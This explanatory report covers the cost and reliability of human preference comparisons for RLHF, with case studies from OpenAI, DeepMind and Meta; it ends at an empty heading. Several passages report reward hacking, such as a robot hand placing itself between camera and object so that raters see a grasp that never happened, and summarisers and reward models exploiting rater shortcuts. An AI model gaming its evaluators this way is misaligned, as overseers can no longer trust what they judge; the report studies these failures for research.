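# Human preference data for training AI: what it costs and where human judgement fails

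## How human comparisons train a model, and what sets their cost

Human preference data records people's judgements about which of two or more outputs from an AI model is better. Companies collect it to train and test the language models behind chatbots. These people are called raters, and a comparison is one rater's judgement of the outputs for one request. The best-known use of comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a second model, the reward model, to the raters' choices and then train the main model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

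A comparison costs money because someone has to look at both outputs, and it does harm if they pick the wrong one. Both the price and the risk of error vary widely with the task. Anyone can watch two short clips of a simulated robot and tell which one shows it walking. Comparing two legal memos takes a lawyer much longer, and a second lawyer may disagree with the choice.

### Why developers ask people to compare

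Some tasks come with a score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda written mostly at DeepMind, gives the examples of Atari games, which count points, and board games, which end with a winner. A training program can raise such a score without asking anyone. Answering email or running a business has no built-in score. Doing it well depends entirely on what the person who wants it done intends, and that person usually can't write those intentions down as a formula. Rough substitutes tend to fail when a model optimises them directly. Leike and colleagues cite the automatic scores that researchers use for machine translation and generated images, which yield degenerate results when used this way.

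Another way around the missing formula is to have people write ideal answers and train the model to imitate them. Developers do this too, usually before RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, explains that they don't rely on imitation alone because good written answers are slow and expensive to produce, and for qualities like politeness or creativity there is no single correct answer to copy. Choosing between two candidates is often much easier than writing a perfect answer. Imitation also doesn't usually produce a student far better than the teacher, as Leike and colleagues note, because a teacher who demonstrates a task must already know roughly how to do it well.

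Training a model on human comparisons relies on judging work being easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues assume this holds for many tasks but not all, and support the assumption with an analogy from computer science. Finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponential time with known algorithms, while checking a proposed trip is quick. They note that the assumption fails when the output is only a yes or no, because judging whether the answer is right is then about as hard as answering the question. They suggest also asking for an explanation, which is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. That helps only if the reader can tell a sound explanation from a merely plausible one, and nobody has a mechanical check for essays like the one for round trips.

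### From a choice to a score

A comparison starts with a request and two outputs. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public collection of people's feedback on many language models. A person asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. The model Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer, which added one comparison to the dataset, made up of the request, the chosen output and the rejected one.

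Developers then build the reward model. The usual recipe, which Lambert sets out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is to take a language model and attach a small final layer that outputs a single number for any request and answer. To turn two such numbers into a prediction about a rater's choice, developers use the Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952. If output A has score a and output B has score b, then

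P(rater prefers A) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Suppose the reward model gives GPT-4's answer a score of 2 and the other answer a score of 1. It then predicts that a rater would choose GPT-4's answer e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 73% of the time. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

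Training compares this prediction with the rater's choice. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to that choice. Here it is 0.31 if the rater picked GPT-4's answer and 1.31 if the rater picked the other. Over thousands of comparisons, an algorithm adjusts the reward model to lower the average penalty.

The raters are then not needed for a while. The main model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A limited number of human judgements can therefore guide a much larger number of training steps. But the reward model only approximates the raters' judgement, so the main model may learn to produce outputs that score well without being good. To limit this, developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.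 Some skip the reward model and train the main model directly on the comparisons, a method known as direct preference optimization. This is simpler and takes less computing, but it still requires comparisons.

The formula simplifies how people judge. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on the same subject, shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. There is no right answer, and whichever poem a rater picks, the reward model has to reduce tone, length, honesty and taste to one number. The classical theory that justifies using one number requires consistent preferences, but Lambert argues that real preferences drift over time and depend on how the question is put.

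The basic formula also treats all raters as interchangeable. Liu and colleagues describe a common fix, which multiplies the gap between the two outputs' scores by a number representing the rater's reliability. With a gap of 1, a rater whose reliability is 2 picks the higher-scoring output 88% of the time, and a rater at 0.5 only 62%. Their survey also reports that a reward model tends to learn more from close calls, because a pair whose outcome is nearly certain adds little information. Raters get close calls wrong most often, so a developer can't save much by sending raters only easy pairs.

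### What a dataset costs

For a dataset in which several raters may look at the same pair of outputs, the bill is roughly

cost = pairs × raters per pair × hours per judgement × hourly pay + recruiting, checking and discarded work

Having one rater judge each of 10,000 pairs costs $25,000, or $2.50 a judgement, if each judgement takes five minutes and raters earn $30 an hour. If each judgement takes an hour and raters earn $100 an hour, the total is $1 million. These are round figures for illustration, and actual pay varies widely.

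Lambert describes how a developer buys comparisons from a specialist vendor. They first agree on detailed instructions, including corner cases and priorities. Data then arrives in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a contract of about $500,000, which Lambert counts as a smaller one. The early weeks go largely on calibration, and the developer can expect to discard a larger share of those batches. A developer who discards a quarter of all judgements pays a third more for each one that remains. Developers have to book weeks ahead for raters in high demand, such as those who can judge mathematics or code. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of comparison data probably never reaches a final model.

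Part of a comparison dataset also loses its value when the main model changes, and the developer then buys more comparisons from the vendor. Developers prefer on-policy data, meaning comparisons of outputs from the model now in training or a close relative of it, because different models write differently and a reward model is most reliable on the kind of text it was trained on. How much value old comparisons lose is somewhat unclear. Lambert, writing as a practitioner, calls the need for on-policy data poorly documented, and there is little public data to check his account against because collection is among the most opaque parts of the business.

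### How errors multiply the cost

One remedy for unreliable raters is to ask several and take the majority answer. In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) calculated how much this improves accuracy when raters err independently and all have the same accuracy p, the probability of matching the correct answer. A majority of three is right if all three are right, with probability p³, or if exactly two are, with probability 3p²(1 − p).

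If three raters judge independently and each is 90% accurate, their majority vote is right 97% of the time (0.729 for all three being right, plus 0.243 for exactly two). If each is 65% accurate, the majority is right 72% of the time (0.275 + 0.444). Adding more of the weaker raters helps slowly. Fifteen of them reach 89%, and it takes 17 to match the 90% accuracy of one better rater.

| Accuracy of each rater | Raters per pair | Majority is right | Cost per pair at 5 minutes, $30 an hour | Cost per pair at 1 hour, $100 an hour |
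|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 90% | $2.50 | $100 |
| 90% | 3 | 97% | $7.50 | $300 |
| 65% | 3 | 72% | $7.50 | $300 |
| 65% | 17 | 90% | $42.50 | $1,700 |

In the worst case, a task might take twelve times as long to judge and need raters who earn over three times as much, yet are still right only 65% of the time. A verdict that is 90% reliable would then cost $1,700 instead of $2.50, or 680 times as much. For 10,000 pairs, the total would be $17 million instead of $25,000.

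Few developers would buy 17 opinions on every pair, and for training they may not need to. A reward model learns from thousands of comparisons together, so scattered mistakes partly cancel out, and a developer can spend the money on new pairs instead of second opinions. Sheng and colleagues compared these options on 12 datasets, flipping correct labels at random to imitate careless raters. Whether repeated labels were the better purchase depended on how noisy the labels were and what a new example cost. Model outputs are cheap to generate, which favours new pairs. But noise still makes the data less useful. In 100 single judgements, right choices outnumber wrong ones by 80 if raters are 90% accurate, but by only 30 if they are 65% accurate. At 50% accuracy, no amount of data helps, and below 50%, voting makes the labels less accurate. Collecting 17 opinions per pair matters most for test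 sets, where developers want to trust the verdict on each pair.

Hiring better raters can also be more cost-effective than hiring more of them. If three people have accuracies of 55%, 65% and 75%, their majority is right 72% of the time, so the best of them working alone would do better in a third of the hours. But to find out who is best, a developer has to measure each rater's accuracy against an answer key, a set of correct answers that doesn't depend on the raters, and hard tasks often don't have one.

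### Errors that raters share

The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a large enough majority of independent, better-than-chance voters is almost certain to be right. That result depends heavily on the voters' independence. *Jury Theorems*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, warns that people who never talk to each other do not necessarily err independently. They may have read the same misleading evidence or learned the same methods and concepts, and whatever misled one of them has probably misled the others.

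Raters are in this position all the time, because they all read the same two outputs. If the worse answer contains a confident, well-written mistake that only a specialist would catch, a hundred non-specialists would all miss it.

Suppose raters are 80% accurate on four pairs out of five, but on the fifth a persuasive error misleads nearly everyone and accuracy falls to 5%. Their average accuracy is still 65%, but a majority of seventeen votes is now right about 80% of the time instead of 90%. A thousand votes also give 80%, because voting corrects scattered mistakes but not those that most raters share. Changing what raters see or know could help, for example by giving them more time, specialist training or a tool for checking facts.

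Real raters also lack independence in a milder sense, because each one has habits that carry over from item to item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) estimated how many ratings an evaluation needs before a measured difference counts as reliable. Allowing for such habits raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another. AI judges aren't independent either. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 AI judges supplied only about as much information as two independent votes on three language tasks.

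### Agreement and accuracy

Without an answer key, developers usually report agreement, which is how often two raters give the same judgement. Agreement is cheap to measure, but a high rate doesn't necessarily mean the judgements are good.

Under ideal conditions, raters' accuracy determines how often they agree. If two raters choose between two options, err independently and have the same accuracy p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². Two raters who are 90% accurate agree 82% of the time (0.81 + 0.01). Two who are 65% accurate agree 54.5% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Raters can therefore be fairly accurate even when their agreement looks low. The formula also gives the same result for p and 1 − p, so raters who are right only 10% of the time would agree 82% of the time too.

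Agreement is not a reliable guide to accuracy when raters make the same mistakes. In the example with the persuasive mistake, raters agree on 68% of the ordinary pairs and on about 90% of the misleading ones, because nearly all of them get those wrong. This raises overall agreement to 72.5%. From that figure, the formula would give an accuracy of about 84%, when the true figure is 65%. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) write in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that standard agreement measures are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a high-quality dataset.

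Low agreement is also ambiguous, since it can come from mistakes or from differences in taste. MultiPref is a public dataset of 10,461 pairs of outputs from six models, with every pair judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that the two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time. That rate can't be converted into an accuracy, because the raters used a five-point scale and the formula covers only two options. More importantly, many of the pairs may be like the goldfish poems, with no correct answer. If raters disagree about who is president of South Africa, somebody is wrong, but if they disagree about a poem, they may just like different poems. In that case the developer has to decide whose taste to train on, and adding more raters won't settle the question.

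### The worry about scale

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described the problem of scalable oversight before anyone trained a chatbot on human comparisons. Its example is a robot that cleans an office. The ideal measure of the robot's work might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody has that long for every training example. Developers would rely instead on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot could pass those by sweeping the mess under a rug. The paper proposed ways to make better use of limited evaluation time, such as combining a few careful evaluations with many quick ones and learning when the quick ones can be trusted. This version of the problem assumes that careful human judgement is sound but in short supply.

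Leike and colleagues added tasks that people can't judge well. The work may be too technical, like machine code, or too complex, like a corporate network. Its effects may come too late, as when somebody introduces a new gene into an ecosystem. Rewarding a model for writing good fantasy novels would be expensive, if it were possible at all, because a person would have to read every novel in full. They proposed that other models could help by summarising the plot or checking the prose. They also asked whether developers could get an accurate enough reward model from the data they can label "within a realistic budget".

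Later definitions moved further from cost towards ability. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. *AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey of the field, includes both the high cost of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of judging complex behaviour. Both problems remain. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

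The worry combines three claims, each about a different term in the cost formula. The first is that judging takes longer as tasks get harder, which raises the hours per judgement and often the hourly pay. The second is that judgements become less reliable, which raises the number of raters needed per pair, or makes voting useless if the raters share their errors. The third is that training still needs a great many judgements, which keeps the number of pairs high. Any of these can be true without the others. A difficult piece of work may have a quick test, and a specialist may stay accurate at a higher wage. The number of pairs could also fall. Leike and colleagues thought a model that had already learned concepts like fairness and cooperation might need far less feedback than one starting from nothing.

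## Simulated robots and short summaries: judgements that take seconds or minutes

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI, at first with DeepMind, used human comparisons to train simulated robots and later models that wrote short summaries. The projects are dated, since these tasks are now easy for models, but the researchers published more detail than most developers do about how they hired raters, how long the work took and what went wrong.

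### Judging clips in seconds

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs without giving them access to any score. Raters watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and pressed an arrow key for left, right, tie or "can't tell". Their instructions were to pick the clip in which better things happened, and a line or two explained what that meant for each task. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, "better" meant moving to the right, with height as the tiebreaker. Before judging Atari clips, raters played the game for five minutes. They took three to five seconds per answer on average.

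The researchers chose the length of the clips to save raters' time. Raters took a while to work out what they were looking at in very short clips, but for longer clips, judging time grew roughly in line with length. The researchers looked for the shortest clip at which judging time grew this way, so that raters spent little of their paid time getting oriented.

Their best-known result is a backflip. Hopper began by moving at random, and the researchers repeatedly picked whichever of two clips looked more like a flip. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could flip, land upright and do it again. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot went through about 70 hours of simulated experience in the process. The team also spent two hours writing a scoring formula for a backflip by hand, and the resulting flip was less elegant. (The researchers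 gave the backflip feedback themselves, so they knew exactly what they wanted. Contractors did most of the judging on the standard tasks.)

People looked at less than 1% of the robot's behaviour, and the reward model scored the rest. Christiano and colleagues estimate that this cut the human input needed roughly a thousandfold. To reduce the number of comparisons needed further, they trained several reward models and sent raters the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

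The standard robot tasks took 700 comparisons each and the Atari games took 5,500 each, or between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari comparisons cost about $36, or 0.7 cents each, assuming five hours of work at the US minimum wage. The computing for the same run cost about $25, so they saw little point in reducing the cost of raters further.

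### How good the quick judgements were

Atari games keep score, so the researchers could repeat the training with a simulated rater that always preferred the clip with more points. On most games, human comparisons worked about as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse. Often, 5,500 human comparisons worked about as well as 3,300 simulated ones, which is 40% fewer. The researchers suggest that the gap may be partly due to human mistakes, inconsistency between contractors and the uneven pace at which they worked.

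*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), a follow-up, measured the mistakes directly and reports that raters got between 5% and 10% of comparisons wrong. This made little difference in most games but did significant harm in one, Montezuma's Revenge. Christiano and colleagues had allowed for such mistakes in their formula by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers would be right by luck, so the assumption amounts to a 5% error rate even on the most obvious pairs.

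Some clips were too short to judge well. In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its blocks, and a clip of under two seconds can be confusing. With human comparisons, the program never beat the first level. But people sometimes gave better guidance than the official score. In the racing game Enduro, raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car, which helped the program long before it could overtake one.

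Raters also had to keep comparing new clips as the program improved, an early example of the need for on-policy data, meaning judgements of the program's current behaviour. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes a Pong-playing program that stopped receiving human feedback early in training. It learned to hit the ball back and forth endlessly instead of trying to win the point. The reward model had learned from clips of a much weaker player and overrated behaviour that no rater had judged.

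A robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, and raters judged it from video. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

Anyone can tell whether a hand is holding something if they can see it properly, but the camera angle prevented that. Everyone watching that video would have seen the same illusion, so more votes or an expert in robotics wouldn't have helped much unless someone had asked for another camera. The white lines were an easy fix because the researchers had noticed the trick and knew what information was missing.

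### Raters who rewarded copying

The next project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), moved to text. It started from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and hired raters through the data company Scale AI. Each rater read a passage and chose the best of four outputs. Offering four outputs spreads the effort of reading the passage over more options. The reward model's formula extends to four outputs by making the probability of choosing A equal to eᵃ divided by the sum of the same term for all four.

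About 5,000 comparisons were enough to teach GPT-2 a simple change of style, such as continuing a story more cheerfully or more vividly. Summarising worked less well, even with 60,000 comparisons. The model had to summarise either news articles or posts from the discussion site Reddit whose writers had added their own short summary under the label "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). It learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles.

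Raters preferred the model's summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They slightly preferred an even cruder method, copying the first three sentences of the text, to the model's summaries. The researchers disagreed and thought the human summaries captured the overall message better.

Copying had one advantage, since sentences taken from the source are usually accurate. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model and found that 26 of the copying model's were accurate, compared with 8 from a model trained to imitate human summaries. Raters had instructions to penalise information that wasn't in the source but none about copying, so a careful rater could reasonably have favoured copied text.

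But copying also suited raters in a hurry. To check a paraphrase, a rater has to understand both the post and the summary, then look for swapped names or invented details. A rater can check a copied sentence just by finding it in the source, but that doesn't show whether it was the right sentence to copy, which they can judge only by reading the whole post. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes the raters' shortcut as "if the summary copies, then select it."

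Scale AI caught raters using a similar shortcut on the style task, which asked them to choose the most vividly descriptive continuation. The best answer was very often the longest. *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week* (2019) explains that raters who picked the longest option passed the company's quality checks and earned far more than they would have by working honestly. The checks were hidden test questions whose answers several trusted raters had already agreed on. When staff noticed that the average time per task was falling, they added test questions whose longest option was wrong.

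Such problems were hard to catch because the project moved so fast. OpenAI wanted comparisons of the model's current output, so Scale AI had to return answers within 30 minutes, at about 5,000 an hour. Normally Scale AI would have sent a task to several people or held back a batch while it checked the raters. Here one person judged each task and the answer went straight into training. By the time Scale AI identified a poor rater, the reward model might already have learned from their answers. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that "the limiting factor in our experiments is data quality" and planned to collect comparisons in batches instead.

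They also described a coding error that reversed the reward on the cheerfulness task, so the model learned to write whatever raters liked least. Raters had instructions to mark down sexually explicit text, and soon the model wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested giving raters a way to stop a run, like the cord that Toyota's factory workers can pull to halt the production line.

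### Slower judgements and closer supervision

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried again with Reddit posts and changed how they worked with raters. They collected and publicly released 64,832 comparisons. About two thirds of the posts in the underlying dataset were about relationships, and none needed specialist knowledge.

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that the researchers first did many comparisons themselves and discussed their disagreements with a few early raters, then wrote the instructions. They hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, so rushing no longer raised a rater's pay.

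New raters received paid training, in which they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. These raters could ask questions in a shared chat room, come to office hours or discuss disputed cases on a video call. The researchers compared raters on a shared pool of tasks, which made up 10% to 20% of each rater's work, and dismissed the weakest performers.

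The judging procedure also made it harder for raters to skip the reading. Before seeing the post, a rater read each summary and wrote down what they took it to mean. This often revealed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would have missed. The rater then read the post and marked which summary was better, and how sure they were, on a nine-point scale.

Stiennon and colleagues put the total at "thousands of labeler hours". If that means at least 2,000 hours, each comparison took nearly two minutes or more, around 30 times as long as judging a pair of robot clips. At the minimum wage that Christiano and colleagues assumed, 2,000 hours would cost about $14,500. This minimum excludes higher wages and the considerable time the researchers spent on supervision.

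Some pairs remained hard even with all this help. In one post, a bride whose mother had left when she was 14 feared she would cry while trying on wedding dresses with her future mother-in-law. One summary covered her worries about both the dresses and her bridesmaids, but wrongly described her as having doubts about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but mentioned only the fear of crying and causing offence. Four raters chose the broader summary and three chose the accurate one.

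### What the supervision bought

The two summary projects reported agreement on different scales. Choosing at random produces 25% agreement with four options and 50% with two. The brackets show how far each figure lies between chance and perfect agreement, which allows a rough comparison.

| Reddit summaries | Ziegler and colleagues, best of four | Stiennon and colleagues, better of two |
|---|---|---|
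| Two raters | 46% (28% of the way) | 72% (44%) |
| A rater and a researcher | 38% (17%) | 77% (54%) |
| Two researchers | 61% (48%) | 73% (46%) |

The researchers agreed with each other about equally well in both projects, so the task probably hadn't become much clearer, but raters agreed with the researchers much more in the later one. In 2019, raters agreed with each other somewhat more than with the researchers. This would be expected if many of them used the same shortcut, but the samples were small and it could be chance. The 77% comes from one subset of the data. Across all the training comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues estimate 73%, which is 46% of the way and still a large improvement.

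Taking the majority of three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If errors were independent, every pair had a right answer, and raters and researchers were equally accurate, 72% agreement would imply an accuracy of 83%, and a majority of three would agree with a researcher 78% of the time. The observed 77% is close to that, so most of the remaining disagreement looks like random error, although this test can't detect mistakes that raters and researchers share. The team still usually bought only one judgement per pair so that they could cover more pairs.

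They also found that judgements raters had marked as unsure were less useful than confident ones but still worth including, and that leaving out the weaker raters brought no improvement. Doubling the number of comparisons improved the reward model's predictions of raters' choices by only about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the size of the reward model improved them by about 1.8 points without any more work from raters.

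The summaries themselves were clearly better. Raters preferred those from a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. We can't tell how much of the improvement over 2019 came from supervising raters, because Stiennon and colleagues also used larger models, collected data in batches and changed the training method.

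Better supervision didn't remove every bias. Raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models learned to write up to the length limit. Adjusting for length reduced the larger model's win rate against human summaries from 70% to 65%. The reward model was more biased towards length than people were. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. If the researchers optimized too heavily for the reward model's score, the summaries eventually got worse. In one example from OpenAI, the summary of a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to take up gymnastics was garbled and misspelt, and said he was stubbornly putting it off.

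The 2020 project also suggests that the 2019 raters were a little less careless than they seemed. On news articles, the new raters again scored the first three sentences above the human-written summaries. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 cases where the gap was large and decided that the raters' judgements were reasonable. In 13 cases the human summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. These summaries were really highlights from news sites, often written for people who had already read the headline. On Reddit posts, though, simple copying did poorly in 2020, whereas the 2019 raters had preferred the first three sentences to the human summary 97% of the time.

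By 2024 the Reddit task had become an exercise for people learning to reproduce RLHF. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes freely available models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters that beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model OpenAI had released, when GPT-3.5 judged the summaries. Other researchers have since used AI feedback instead of human raters on the same posts. OpenAI moved on to summaries of whole books, which no rater can check against the source in two minutes.

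## Llama 2: more than a million comparisons

People ask chatbots for all sorts of things, so raters can't specialise in one narrow task as the summary raters did. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI dealt with this when it built InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that follows written instructions. Most of the requests came from customers trying out earlier versions, who wanted adverts, baby names, career advice or, in one typical example, a story about a bear who goes to the beach.

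About 40 contractors judged the outputs. OpenAI tested how well they recognised sensitive content and how often they ranked outputs in the same order as the researchers. Each rater ranked between four and nine outputs for one request. A ranking of four outputs contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the 33,000 requests yielded between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. Ranking saves a lot of reading, but the pairs overlap and give less information than the same number of separate comparisons. When the researchers shuffled the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted, meaning it partly memorised its training data. Treating all the pairs from one request as a single training example fixed this.

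Raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, about as often as OpenAI's researchers had agreed with each other on Reddit summaries. A second group, who hadn't taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so the test doesn't seem to have been necessary for high agreement. To save money, OpenAI had only one rater judge most of the comparisons. The reward model predicted the raters' choices 72.4% of the time, about as well as a second rater would have done. For raters whose judgements weren't in its training data, its accuracy was 69.6%.

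The raters' instructions probably gave InstructGPT its odd habit of hedging. OpenAI asked raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, which Ouyang and colleagues suspect was the cause. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. More raters wouldn't have helped, because they would have followed the same instruction.

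### How Meta collected its comparisons

Meta collected comparisons on a larger scale for Llama 2-Chat, the chatbot version of a model it released in 2023. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last, as more raters joined and they all got faster.

Meta first paid people to write ideal answers. It stopped after collecting 27,540 because the model's own answers were often as good, and it put more of the effort into comparisons. Candidates for the rating work took four tests. In one, they graded and ranked answers to 31 questions, and they passed only if they matched the choices of Meta's staff on more than 26. This made raters likely to agree with Meta's staff, even where the staff were wrong.

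Each rater wrote a request and then chose between two answers from different versions of the model. The rater therefore knew what the request meant, whereas InstructGPT's raters often had to guess what a customer wanted. Lambert lists as an open question whether the same person should write the request and judge the answers, since people may favour an answer that flatters them. Showing two answers at a time, instead of up to nine, gave Meta a wider variety of requests for the same amount of judging.

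Raters couldn't declare a tie, but they labelled their preferred response "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure".

Meta collected judgements of helpfulness and safety separately. Detailed instructions for making a bomb could be helpful to the person who asked for them, and a rater asked only which answer was "better" would have to decide how much that helpfulness counted. On the safety task, Meta asked raters to write requests that might provoke a bad answer and to mark which answers were safe. Both answers were safe in 47% of the comparisons, neither was in 35%, and only the preferred one was in 18%. Meta left out every case where the rater preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it assumed that people would prefer the safer answer, so on this point the data reflect Meta's view rather than the raters'.

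Meta then trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The safety score replaced the helpfulness score if the request looked risky or if the answer scored very low on safety.

### Why Meta kept collecting

Meta trained five successive versions of the chatbot with RLHF. Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade when the chatbot's answers change, so before each new round of training Meta had raters compare answers from the latest versions.

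The raters' job also got harder as the model improved. Both answers were often good, and the share of pairs that raters marked as nearly equal rose dramatically over the 14 batches. Meta also asked for harder requests and longer conversations. The average length of a conversation plus one answer grew from 547 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the first batch to 1,008 in the last. By the last batch, raters probably took longer over each comparison and were less certain of their choices. A developer who pays the same amount for every comparison may therefore get less for the money as the model improves.

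Meta trained its first reward models partly on public datasets, including OpenAI's summary comparisons, and kept using them because they did no visible harm. Meta also learned to keep the chatbot's old answers. One version was trained only on the best answers from the version just before it, and it got worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by adding back the best answers from all earlier versions.

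Old comparisons can still help train a reward model to recognise good answers in general, but they contain no examples of faults that only a newer model has. Lambert cites research finding that comparisons of a model's own outputs work better for RLHF than popular datasets that pool answers from many models.

### Clear pairs and close calls

Meta set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch and checked how often its reward models predicted the rater's choice. Guessing would score 50%.

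| Rater's verdict on the chosen answer | Helpfulness choices predicted | Safety choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

There was no answer key, so these figures can't separate the reward model's mistakes from the raters' inconsistency, though both probably matter. Raters also agreed less on close pairs, and when an unsure rater picks almost at random, no model can reliably predict the choice. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clear pairs matters most, which seems reasonable because a user loses little by getting the slightly worse of two good answers. But clear pairs became less common as the chatbot improved.

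Meta used the strength of each preference in training too. It subtracted a margin, m, from the gap between the two scores, so the predicted probability of the rater's choice became

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b − m))

Suppose the chosen answer scores one point more than the other. Without a margin, the penalty is 0.31, as in the example about South Africa's president. With a margin of 3, the larger of the two values Meta tried for "significantly better" pairs, the penalty is 2.13, and training pushes the scores much further apart. The margin improved accuracy only slightly, from 79.1% to 80.7% on the clearest pairs and from 62.5% to 62.9% overall.

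When Meta tested the finished chatbot, it had three raters judge each item and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement on helpfulness ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 and was lowest when the two chatbots being compared were about equally good. Agreement on the safety of Llama 2-Chat averaged 0.92, partly because its answers were rarely unsafe. Agreement was lower for chatbots that gave unsafe answers more often.

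### What more data buys

The reward models were still improving when the collection ended, and Touvron and colleagues concluded that more comparisons would improve them further. More data can also make a reward model harder to exploit.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied this at OpenAI. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of people. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised outputs for a small model's score and scored them with the gold model as well. The gold score rose at first and later fell.

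In one method, the main model writes n answers and the small reward model picks the best. The gold score then followed

R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the main model would normally write. α is how quickly real quality improves at first, and β is how quickly exploitation cancels the improvement. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, quality peaks at 2.5 when d is 5, and the gain is gone by d = 10. If β is 0.2, the peak comes at d = 2.5 and is half as high.

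Reward models trained on less data were exploited sooner, and the outputs reached lower gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times was no better than going over them once.

But the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a similar experiment with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again using a model in place of human raters. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The tallest person in a large crowd isn't enormously tall for a similar reason. The tallest of 10 random people is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above average, the tallest of 100 about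 2.5, and the tallest of 1,000 about 3.2, so each tenfold increase in the crowd adds less than the one before.

If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, increasing M from 100,000 to a million would raise the gain by only about 10%. The pattern held when the researchers added enough random noise to reverse a third of the judgements. A plain logarithm fitted some of the data almost equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns.

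This is compatible with Meta's result, because a curve like this never goes completely flat. But the experiment used answers from one fixed model, while Meta's model kept changing, so some of the value of Meta's later batches probably came from how recent they were rather than from the larger total.

### Buying from a vendor

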